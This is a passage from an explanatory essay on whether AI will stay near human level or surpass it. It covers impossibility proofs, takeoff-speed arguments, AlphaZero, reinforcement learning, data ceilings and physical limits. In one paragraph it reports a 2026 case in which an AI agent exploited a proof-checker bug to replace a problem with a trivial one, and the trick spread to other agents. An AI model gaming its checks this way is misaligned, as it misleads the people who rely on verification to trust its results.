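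Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The advantage ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. For example, suppose that one of two possible behaviours is right, *n* is 100 and ε is 1/*n*. A program that is right 51% of the time then passes. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

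The proof works by contradiction and starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that the puzzle is intractable, under the standard assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

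If a fast method for learning human behaviour existed, the solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If any program clearly beat 50%, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, there would almost certainly be none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such learning method can exist.

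Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also rule out Hanson's piecemeal route, because if engineers could quickly model the parts of cognition and quickly join them together, they would have a fast method for the whole, and that would contradict their proof.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof uses no facts about people. Every step still holds if one replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same reasoning would also "prove" that no program can feasibly learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

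According to Guerzhoy, the paper mistakenly uses the symbol 𝒟 for two different things. It stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the engineer's task, but for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. A learning method could work well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's strings, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's result. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, but computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

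Human behaviour is far from an arbitrary pattern. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and most strings of letters are not sentences anyone would say. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for methods that suit its structure, as convolutional networks suit photographs. It would be easy to find small parts of human behaviour that no program can learn to predict, such as messages a person encrypts with a secret random key, but these have little to do with whether AI can do people's jobs. Guerzhoy does not claim that human cognition is learnable from data, and nobody has proved that it is.

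This objection seems decisive against the theorem as an argument about people. Even if the theorem held, it would not limit how far AI could exceed human performance, because it defines success as resemblance to human behaviour. A chess program that beats everyone does so partly with moves that no person would play, and those moves would be errors by the theorem's standard.

### From a late arrival to a small lead

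Written out in steps, the inference from difficulty to a small lead looks like this:

1. Human cognition is very hard to reproduce.
2. Therefore, AI will reach parity with people late.
3. After parity, AI will improve only slowly.
4. Therefore, AI will be only modestly better than people for many years after parity.

The difficulty of reproducing human cognition is a good reason to expect AI to take a long time to reach human level. But early systems would stay close to human level only if progress were also slow after that point, which the difficulty doesn't establish.

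If an AI gains *r* points a year after parity, its lead over a fixed human level after *t* years is *r* × *t*, and the date of parity does not appear in the formula. Suppose that one program draws level with the best human chess player in 1997 and another, for whatever reason, does so only in 2050. Each then gains 50 Elo points a year. The first program leads by 500 points in 2007 and the second leads by 500 points in 2060. At that point each has an expected score against the best human of

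1 / (1 + 10^(−500/400)) ≈ 95%

The 53-year delay did not affect the margin. In contrast, a program that drew level in 2050 and gained only 5 points a year would lead by 50 points in 2060, with an expected score of 57%. At that rate, it would take a century to build the 500-point lead.

Slow progress before parity is still some evidence about progress afterwards, but its strength depends on why progress was slow. Chess programs improved at nearly the same rate before and after they passed the best players, so their slow approach was a good guide to what followed. Go programs spent decades at amateur level, then passed the professionals within months once DeepMind used a new method. If AI takes a long time to reach parity because every gain is slow, progress will probably stay slow for a while afterwards. If it takes a long time because researchers lack one necessary method, the delay is weak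 evidence about how fast progress will be once they have it.

Hanson expects a long wait for human-level AI but rapid change after it arrives. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he puts his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150. But he expects that once such AI is as cheap to rent as human workers, the world economy could double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. A typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The whole economy can't grow that fast because factories cannot make workers, a limit that human-level AI would remove. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he allows roughly a decade for the transition to such growth. Faster economic growth does not require any single AI to be cleverer than a person, so Hanson's forecast is compatible with a small margin over humans in quality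 of thought, but not in speed and number.

### What would keep the lead small

Many independent bottlenecks could keep AI's lead small after parity. Suppose a job requires ten skills, the result is only as good as the weakest of them, and researchers can improve one skill at a time, by 50 points a year. If all ten skills start at human level, performance on the whole job rises by an average of 5 points a year, as in the slow chess example. But the lead stays small only if the skills reach human level at about the same time. If nine of them are already far ahead, researchers can concentrate on the tenth, and performance on the job rises by 50 points a year until another skill becomes the weakest. The argument also assumes that no method improves several skills at once, but new rounds of training have tended to improve language models in many subjects together.

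A rise in the research needed for each gain would have a similar effect. Suppose each further gain of 50 points takes twice as much research as the one before, and the amount of research done per year stays the same. If the first gain takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. After ten years the lead is about 170 points instead of 500, and the expected score is 73% instead of 95%. Growth in the amount of research done per year would offset some or all of this slowdown. To keep the first human-level systems near human level, the research needed for each gain would also have to start rising steeply at about that level. The difficulty of reproducing human cognition is no reason to expect this, since a problem can be hard up to the human level and no harder beyond it.

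If early systems depend on human examples for training, that would be a reason to expect them to stay close to human level, because examples are scarce above the level of the best people.

### One missing method

Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, starts from the same difficulty in *Foom & Doom 1* but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks human brains use a learning method, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that nobody has yet discovered. In his view, language models lack it, and developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. He thinks that once someone discovers it, AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond people within two years.

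Whether such a core exists depends partly on how the brain works, which has long been disputed. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, which is close to Hanson's, with the view that most of its abilities come from a single general learning algorithm. The second view goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a similar structure throughout.

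Byrnes favours the single-algorithm view. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and people went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. The instructions for building a brain must also fit into the genome, which is small. Erdil calculates that storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, whereas the whole genome holds less than one gigabyte. So the genome can't list the connections. It can specify only such things as the brain's layout, its learning method and some basic instincts, and the brain has to learn the rest during life. This is strong evidence that people learn most of what they know, but a genome of that size still has room for a learning method with many separate parts.

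Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results of the new method to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He reads the AI 2027 scenario as assuming millions of person-years for the same step. His estimate doesn't rely on AI improving itself, though he thinks that could shorten the step further. His analogy is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little more, because a system that reached human level without copying people isn't limited to that level.

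Byrnes also expects the new method to need so little computing power that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that almost all progress in AI since 2012 has depended on rapidly growing computing power. Byrnes answers that a very different learning method would have a very different relation between computing power and performance. That is possible, but the brain is the only working example.

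Byrnes challenges people who expect slower progress to name an obstacle that would let a system do impressive work yet keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. One candidate is that the brain's learning method combines many separate tricks (say, twenty), each hard to find. Natural selection builds things up through small changes that are mostly useful on their own, so a brain with only ten of the tricks would probably have worked too, just less well. A developer who had found ten might have a system about as capable as an unskilled worker, or one that matched experts at an enormous cost, and might need years to find the others. Byrnes thinks that once researchers understood the outline, they would quickly find any missing pieces in the 100,000 or so existing papers about the brain. Nobody knows how many pieces there are, and most of the disagreement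 about how long AI would stay near human level on this route is about that number.

Byrnes also assumes, without arguing for it, that language models will never reach superintelligence. His main example of what they cannot do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence, and he grants that he could be wrong. If he is, AI may surpass humans without the missing method.

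In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson accepts that reproducing human cognition could be difficult and still end in a sudden jump in at least one case. That case is whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer. Hanson points out that an almost correct model would be useless, while a correct one would work as well as the person. If computers were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could immediately run many fast copies. He considers this relatively unlikely because he expects computing still to be expensive when the scans and models are ready. An emulation would start at human level in the quality of its thinking, but the price of hardware would determine how many copies could run and how fast, and therefore whether the change was sudden or gradual.

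### Outperforming people without copying them

An AI can outperform people without reproducing human cognition. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, although nobody had modelled how people do arithmetic. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in about ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky hoped for an AI quite unlike a human mind "because it worked better". He called the human brain a bad design, citing the Wason selection task, a short logic puzzle in which most people choose the wrong cards to turn over to test a rule.

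Still, the brain is better than current AI in some ways. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use more computation than this in training, and they learn from far more data, so if their methods were as efficient as the brain's, they should be better than people at everything. Developers can often make up for less efficient methods with more data, as they did with language. Where data are scarce, or where evolution has refined a skill for hundreds of millions of years, developers may have to find methods closer to the brain's, which could take a long time. But a longer delay in reaching parity across most tasks would also give AI more time to pull ahead at the skills it mastered first.

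## Can AI trained on human work surpass it?

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The average penalty for wrong predictions is

loss = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*)

Here *p* stands for the probabilities in human writing and *q* for the model's. H(*p*) measures how unpredictable human writing is even to an ideal predictor. D(*p*‖*q*) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones, and is zero only when the two are identical. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore write as people do and make the same mistakes as often as they do. If it did better work than the people it learned from, its loss would rise. This is the main reason to expect such a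 model to level off near their ability.

However, predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. In a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, while the model has to guess it beforehand. So training a model to predict human text doesn't limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. But it doesn't guarantee greater ability either, because a model can reduce its loss much more easily by learning style and common facts than by learning to factor. And a model with greater ability would still produce ordinary human text unless its developers found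 a way to elicit better work.

### Averaging out mistakes

One way for a model to surpass the people it learned from is to always choose its most probable answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on game records from the website Lichess. Three of the models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, with no reward for winning. With suitable settings, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500, well above all the players in their training data. The 1500 model did not surpass its players.

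The setting that mattered was the sampling temperature *T*, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for move *i*, the chance of playing it is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At *T* = 1 the model plays each move as often as the people did. Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the right move and the rest split evenly between five blunders, 8% each. The model is then right 60% of the time at *T* = 1, 92% of the time at *T* = 0.5, and almost always near *T* = 0, although no single player was that reliable. Lowering *T* works like taking a vote among the players, since the right move has the most support and the errors are spread over several others.

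If 60% of the players fall for the same trap and 40% avoid it, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the model's success rate from 40% to 31%. A vote also can't find a move that nobody considers. Zhang and colleagues thought the 1500 model failed because its training games weren't diverse enough. The method helps little where many different answers are good, as in fiction, because the most probable sentence is rarely the best one.

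The gain from averaging is also hard to repeat. When the low-temperature model makes a mistake in a position, it makes the same one every time, so a second model trained on its games would have nothing to average out. Averaging can therefore raise a system somewhat above the players it learned from, by about 500 rating points in the best case here, but it gives no reason to expect the lead to keep growing.

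### How AlphaZero went beyond human play

DeepMind's AlphaZero avoids this limit because it creates its own training data and each round of data is better than the last. Silver and colleagues describe the method in their papers of 2017 and 2018. It works as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also estimates who will win. At first, both outputs are random.
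2. A search program explores about 800 continuations from that position. It spends most of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far.
3. The share of the search that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities. These are usually better than the network's first choice, because the search has looked at what follows from each move.
4. The program picks its move from these probabilities and continues against itself until the rules decide the winner.
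5. Training adjusts the network so that its first choice is closer to the result of the search, and its estimate of the winner is closer to what happened.
6. The cycle starts again. The search now begins from a better first choice, so it finds still better moves.

Training reduces (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The network predicts the result *v* and the move probabilities *p*. The actual result is *z*, and the search produces the move probabilities π.

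This cycle uses no human play, so it continues unchanged when the program reaches human level. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest engines, after four hours of training, although DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Search adds a great deal of strength; in DeepMind's tests of the earlier AlphaGo Zero, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human Go experts. This network predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training.

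The method needs a simulator that shows exactly what each move leads to, and a verdict that is always right. Without such a verdict, a system that trains on its own output cannot distinguish improvements from mistakes. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naively training language models on their own output makes them stop improving and even get worse. They expect better results if developers first use extra computation to improve the model's answers and then train the next model on the improved versions, much as AlphaZero does.

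### Reinforcement learning in language models

Language models can go through a cycle like this one on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result easily and reliably, as with a formal proof or code that has tests. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for good results. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a maths problem, and a checker compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more probable and the reasoning in the others less so, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem.

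The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which received no human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning after its initial training on text. On the AIME, a difficult American school competition, its score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

If all sixteen attempts fail, the method has nothing to reinforce. This limit led to a dispute over whether such training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both were given dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models solved more problems at least once.

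A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80 of 100 problems and no chance on the rest. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60 problems but leaves the model with no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the untrained model solves about 4 and the trained one 54. With a hundred attempts, the untrained model solves nearly 80 and the trained one 60. On this reading, training had made the model more dependable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) gave this view some support by showing that one family of models improved a lot at maths even when the rewards were random. Training with random rewards cannot have taught those models any mathematics, so it must have brought out habits they already had.

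Other researchers disputed that this was the full explanation. Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the trained models still outperformed the original ones. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test with invented functions that rearrange text. Their model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to handle longer combinations it had not been trained on, whereas training on worked examples of the same two-function combinations did not.

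Succeeding once in a very large number of attempts is a poor test of ability. Given enough games, a program that picks random legal chess moves will eventually play one as well as AlphaZero, so by that standard AlphaZero gained no ability from its training. AlphaZero surpassed people by making good moves more probable and then searching again using the improved probabilities. Reliability also matters more in longer tasks, where one wrong step can spoil the whole result.

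By 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no person had proved, so learning from human examples does not strictly limit AI to human performance on tasks where answers can be checked. It is less clear how far the gains spread to other work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited. If it stays limited, AI will far surpass people at tasks that can be verified and stay closer to human level at work that is hard to check.

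### When the human examples run out

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. AI companies already work close to that ceiling. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Developers cannot hire people to produce data above the ceiling, so AI would have to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for a long time about each one or by inventing harder tasks whose results it can check.

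Forethought expects the shortage of examples to slow progress but not stop it. Its essay is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software and each improvement speeds up the next, while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant. In Forethought's illustration, AI with no shortage of examples would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage made every step take 50% longer, the steps would take six months and one and a half months. The near-human interval would grow from five months to seven and a half, but the second step would still be much faster than the first. The 50% is illustrative too, and Forethought's actual estimate is that data problems would probably not make the explosion take more than twice as long.

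The argument depends on the shortage slowing later steps about as much as earlier ones. Call the two steps' original durations *a* and *b*, and the factors by which the shortage lengthens them *m*₁ and *m*₂. Progress still accelerates if

*m*₂ × *b* < *m*₁ × *a*

If the original steps took four months and one month, as in Forethought's example, and *m*₁ = 1.5, the acceleration continues for any *m*₂ below 6, so the conclusion is quite robust. If they took four months and three, any *m*₂ above 2 would end the acceleration. The conclusion therefore depends on already expecting strong acceleration, and the argument about data provides no independent support for that expectation.

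The factor could grow because AI's work will become harder to check. At first, human experts can set tasks that they couldn't solve themselves but can still check. As AI moves further ahead, they will be able to check less and less of its work, and automated checks have weaknesses that a capable system may find. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Rewarding this kind of cheating would teach the next model to cheat. But some agents reported the cheating, and better AI may also build better checks.

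Forethought offers some evidence that the slowdown might be small. In many areas the data have been approaching the human ceiling for years, and progress does not seem to have slowed. If examples have been getting gradually harder to improve, past trends already include that difficulty. The difficulty might even end once AI no longer relies on human examples, and progress would then accelerate more than those trends suggest. Forethought still prefers the view that there is a distinct slowdown at the ceiling, because extracting knowledge from experts is a different activity from creating it.

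New research methods cause a related problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They are good at today's AI research partly because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about today's methods. If AI invents a new method, there won't be nearly as much material about it to learn from, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough. AI might then do worse than human researchers with methods it invented, even while matching them on older ones. Developers could address this by having AI generate many practice examples, or by finding training methods that need less data. The problem would disappear once AI could learn from few examples as well as people do.

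A reader of the essay doubted that an accelerating explosion could start before AI learned more efficiently. Good researchers develop a sense of which experiments are worth running, and in a fast-moving field they have to keep updating it from little evidence. Forethought expects AI to make up for its weakness at this with speed, numbers and constant testing. If the reader is right, AI could match people at most research tasks and still spend years near human level, until somebody found a more efficient way for it to learn.

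Even after such an explosion, AI would lack examples of most other jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share such records, since their private data often protects them from competitors. Still, Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year. That time would count towards the near-human interval, because the interval covers most cognitive tasks, not just AI research.

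### The abstraction barrier

If AI could only rearrange ideas that people already have, more or better examples would not help. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world, then turned them into the words and symbols that models receive ready-made. Lerchner argues that computation can't produce basic new concepts without someone who experiences the world and connects it to the symbols.

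The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. The model would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, and it seems very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics. If so, AI's rapid improvement on human tests may reflect mastery of what people already understand, and progress may slow beyond that. Individual systems could then continue to have ideas of roughly human quality, though many fast copies working together might still form a superintelligence.

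The thought experiment sets a standard that no person has met either. Nobody in 1650 could have reached general relativity from the books of the time, because it took thousands of people more than two centuries to develop the mathematics and make the observations it required. A fairer test would be whether a model could take the next step from the evidence available at some date. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

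In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that it would not. He distinguishes deduction, which derives consequences from premises, from induction, which finds general rules in many observations. In his account, Einstein had too few observations for induction and could not deduce his premises, so he needed abduction, the invention of an explanation that makes sense of the facts. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive Einstein's theory if someone supplied the assumptions, but that it has no mechanism for inventing them. To fix this, he proposes giving AI a model of the physical world in which it can run thought experiments.

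### Models that know only the past

Several groups have tried versions of Hassabis's test. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related. It is hard to credit the good answer fully to the old texts, because Hla used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model on such conflicts between observation and nineteenth-century physics, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*.

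Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it a few example Python programs and asked it to write others. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is modest, but its training text contained no computer code, and larger models of this type did steadily better.

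Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany from modern introductions and misdated documents in its training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak. Any claim that a model had rediscovered relativity would need this kind of check to be credible.

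Failure is also hard to interpret, because these models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026 and their training text is poor. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old books transcribed by standard scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. In the tests so far, small models trained on bad data have not rediscovered modern physics, but hardly anyone would have expected them to.

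Another approach is to test a modern model on disguised history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asked which one reinterpreted the facts. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the names were visible and 48% when they were disguised, about the 50% expected from guessing. Relativity was the only historical case it still got right every time when disguised, because the equations are recognisable whatever the symbols are called. This is good evidence that a model's fluent account of a past discovery may come from memory, though the model was small and the test covered only five cases.

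张 also reports an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obey Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each system instead of finding the law of gravitation. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also recommends using artificial worlds with hidden laws to test whether AI can discover them. If AI could find simple laws there but made no comparable discoveries in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test, which would also be an obstacle for people.

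### New concepts in games and mathematics

AlphaZero is the best counterexample to the broad form of the abstraction barrier. In a study first released in 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating these patterns, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. So a machine trained without human examples had formed ideas that were new to experts but that experts could learn. But AlphaZero could experiment in an exact simulation of chess. Genewein and colleagues accept that learning through interaction may overcome the barrier. In science, that interaction means real experiments, which can go no faster than the chemical reactions or living organisms they study.

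Mathematics needs no laboratory, and software can verify its proofs, so AI has advanced very quickly there. In August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even fully automated proof would leave the deepest work undone. Computers took over calculation, then the manipulation of formulas, and AI is now taking over proof. Ord places choosing questions and creating new fields above all three.

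A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still need to be given statements to prove. One line of a journal can hold more possible statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so the machine could never work through them all. Ord argues that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without considering most of the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence on whether AI can do this. Ord also sees no good way to train AI to do it, because nobody has a reliable automatic score for how interesting a question is.

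In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis writes that once he had found the right definitions for one of his best theorems, stating and proving it was straightforward. He also quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, on AI's attempts at ten research problems in early 2026. Litt thought AI had solved six to eight of them correctly, but noticed that human authors often develop useful new objects and terms along the way, "while the models usually just plow ahead."

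Solving problems and forming concepts are not fully separate, though. Bessis also quotes the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze, who says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought and that people need problems that force a new concept into view. An AI that works on enough hard problems might therefore need new concepts and form them. Mullainathan told *Nature* that AI had already introduced some small new abstractions when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, although it still combined ideas from the existing literature.

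An AI that produces new ideas will also produce many wrong ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) models discovery as guessing at statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle, and derives a limit on how many true guesses a model can expect for each false one. A model that made only statements its data settle would discover nothing. How far AI can go beyond human ideas therefore depends partly on how easily people can tell its true guesses from its false ones. Checking is easy for proofs and slow for physics, and no one yet knows how to check judgments about which questions matter.

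Ord does not expect these areas to remain human forever, and thinks AI might take them over very quickly. His examples also suggest that people are not very good at them. After Euclid, people took another two thousand years to think of the basic ideas of curved space, fractals and geometry in more than three dimensions. These ideas needed no advanced mathematics, and Ord thinks someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon with drawings in the sand.

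## How much room is there above the best people?

Ord's examples from geometry suggest that minds much better than ours are possible, but whether a better mind gets better results depends on the task. At noughts and crosses, any adult who has learned the game can force a draw, so even a superintelligence could not beat them. At multiplying ten-digit numbers, an ordinary computer is more than a billion times as fast as a person. How far AI could exceed people at a task therefore depends both on how far human brains are from the best possible minds and on how much room the task leaves to improve on human performance.

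### How far brains are from physical limits

Bostrom's 2014 book compares the parts of a brain with those of a computer. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal needs at least about a millisecond to cross the brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres, so a computer could be as wide as a small country and still pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

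Fast parts don't guarantee fast thinking, since a large language model may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce a single word. Brains also use energy very efficiently by the standards of current computers, but not by the standards of physics. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. With 20 watts, a device at that limit could erase

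20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Erdil's estimate of the brain's computation up to age 30 implies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would be using at least several hundred thousand times the minimum energy physics allows. Real operations probably erase many bits, which would shrink the gap, and nobody knows how to build a useful computer that runs near the limit. Even so, these figures don't put the physical limit anywhere near the human brain.

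### What AI gains from being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more or better computing hardware. Two of them could directly improve the quality of an AI's work:

- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power lets an AI take more steps of reasoning in the same time, or follow many lines of thought in parallel. Extra search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger in this way, though each further increase may help less.
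- **Working memory and memorisation.** People can keep only about four or five things in mind at once. A language model can hold a whole book in its working memory and has memorised large parts of the internet, though current models still have trouble with very long texts.

The other four mostly add speed and numbers. AI can take in and produce information far faster than people can read or speak. It can move to a faster computer. Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas every new surgeon needs years of training. Copies can also share what they learn, either as records of their experience or directly as changes to their networks. Sharing records has a limit, because an AI that watches someone else's decisions may not learn what other choices would have led to.

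Being digital may also have a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people think in deep abstractions partly because they communicate slowly and so have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange everything it knows might never need such abstractions, and so might never learn to form them, though training on human writing supplies at least some. On balance, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together.

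### Tasks with a ceiling

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, which had built Chinook, proved that neither player can force a win at English draughts. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to check individually. The team worked backwards from finished games and stored the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. It then searched forwards from the opening and showed that each player can always steer the game to a stored position that is at least a draw for them.

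A person who made no mistakes at chess would score 50% against a perfect program. If a champion lost one game in a hundred to that program and drew the rest, the program would score 50.5%, a lead of about 3.5 Elo points. In 2020, the best chess program led the highest-rated human by 676 points. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* offers a reason why even the lead at chess is small compared with the lead at multiplication. Chess rewards judging complex patterns, which some human brains do well, but it also rewards exploring thousands of lines of play, which no human brain does well.

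In medical diagnosis, the available evidence limits how accurate anyone can be. If 100 patients have the same symptoms and test results, but 80 have one disease and 20 have another, the best anyone can do is diagnose the more common disease every time and be right about 80 patients. If the best specialists are right about 77, an AI can beat them by at most three percentage points. A further test might separate the two groups and make it possible to diagnose all 100 correctly, so an AI could gain more by choosing tests well than by interpreting the same results better.

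Weather forecasts have a ceiling because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every *T* days, and a forecast is useless once the starting error *e* has grown to *E*, then

useful range = *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and can grow a hundredfold before the forecast is useless, the forecast can reach about 13 days ahead. Instruments ten times as accurate would add less than a week. A superintelligence with the old instruments and a perfect model of the atmosphere would still be limited to about 13 days. In real weather, errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than this, so better instruments would add even less time.

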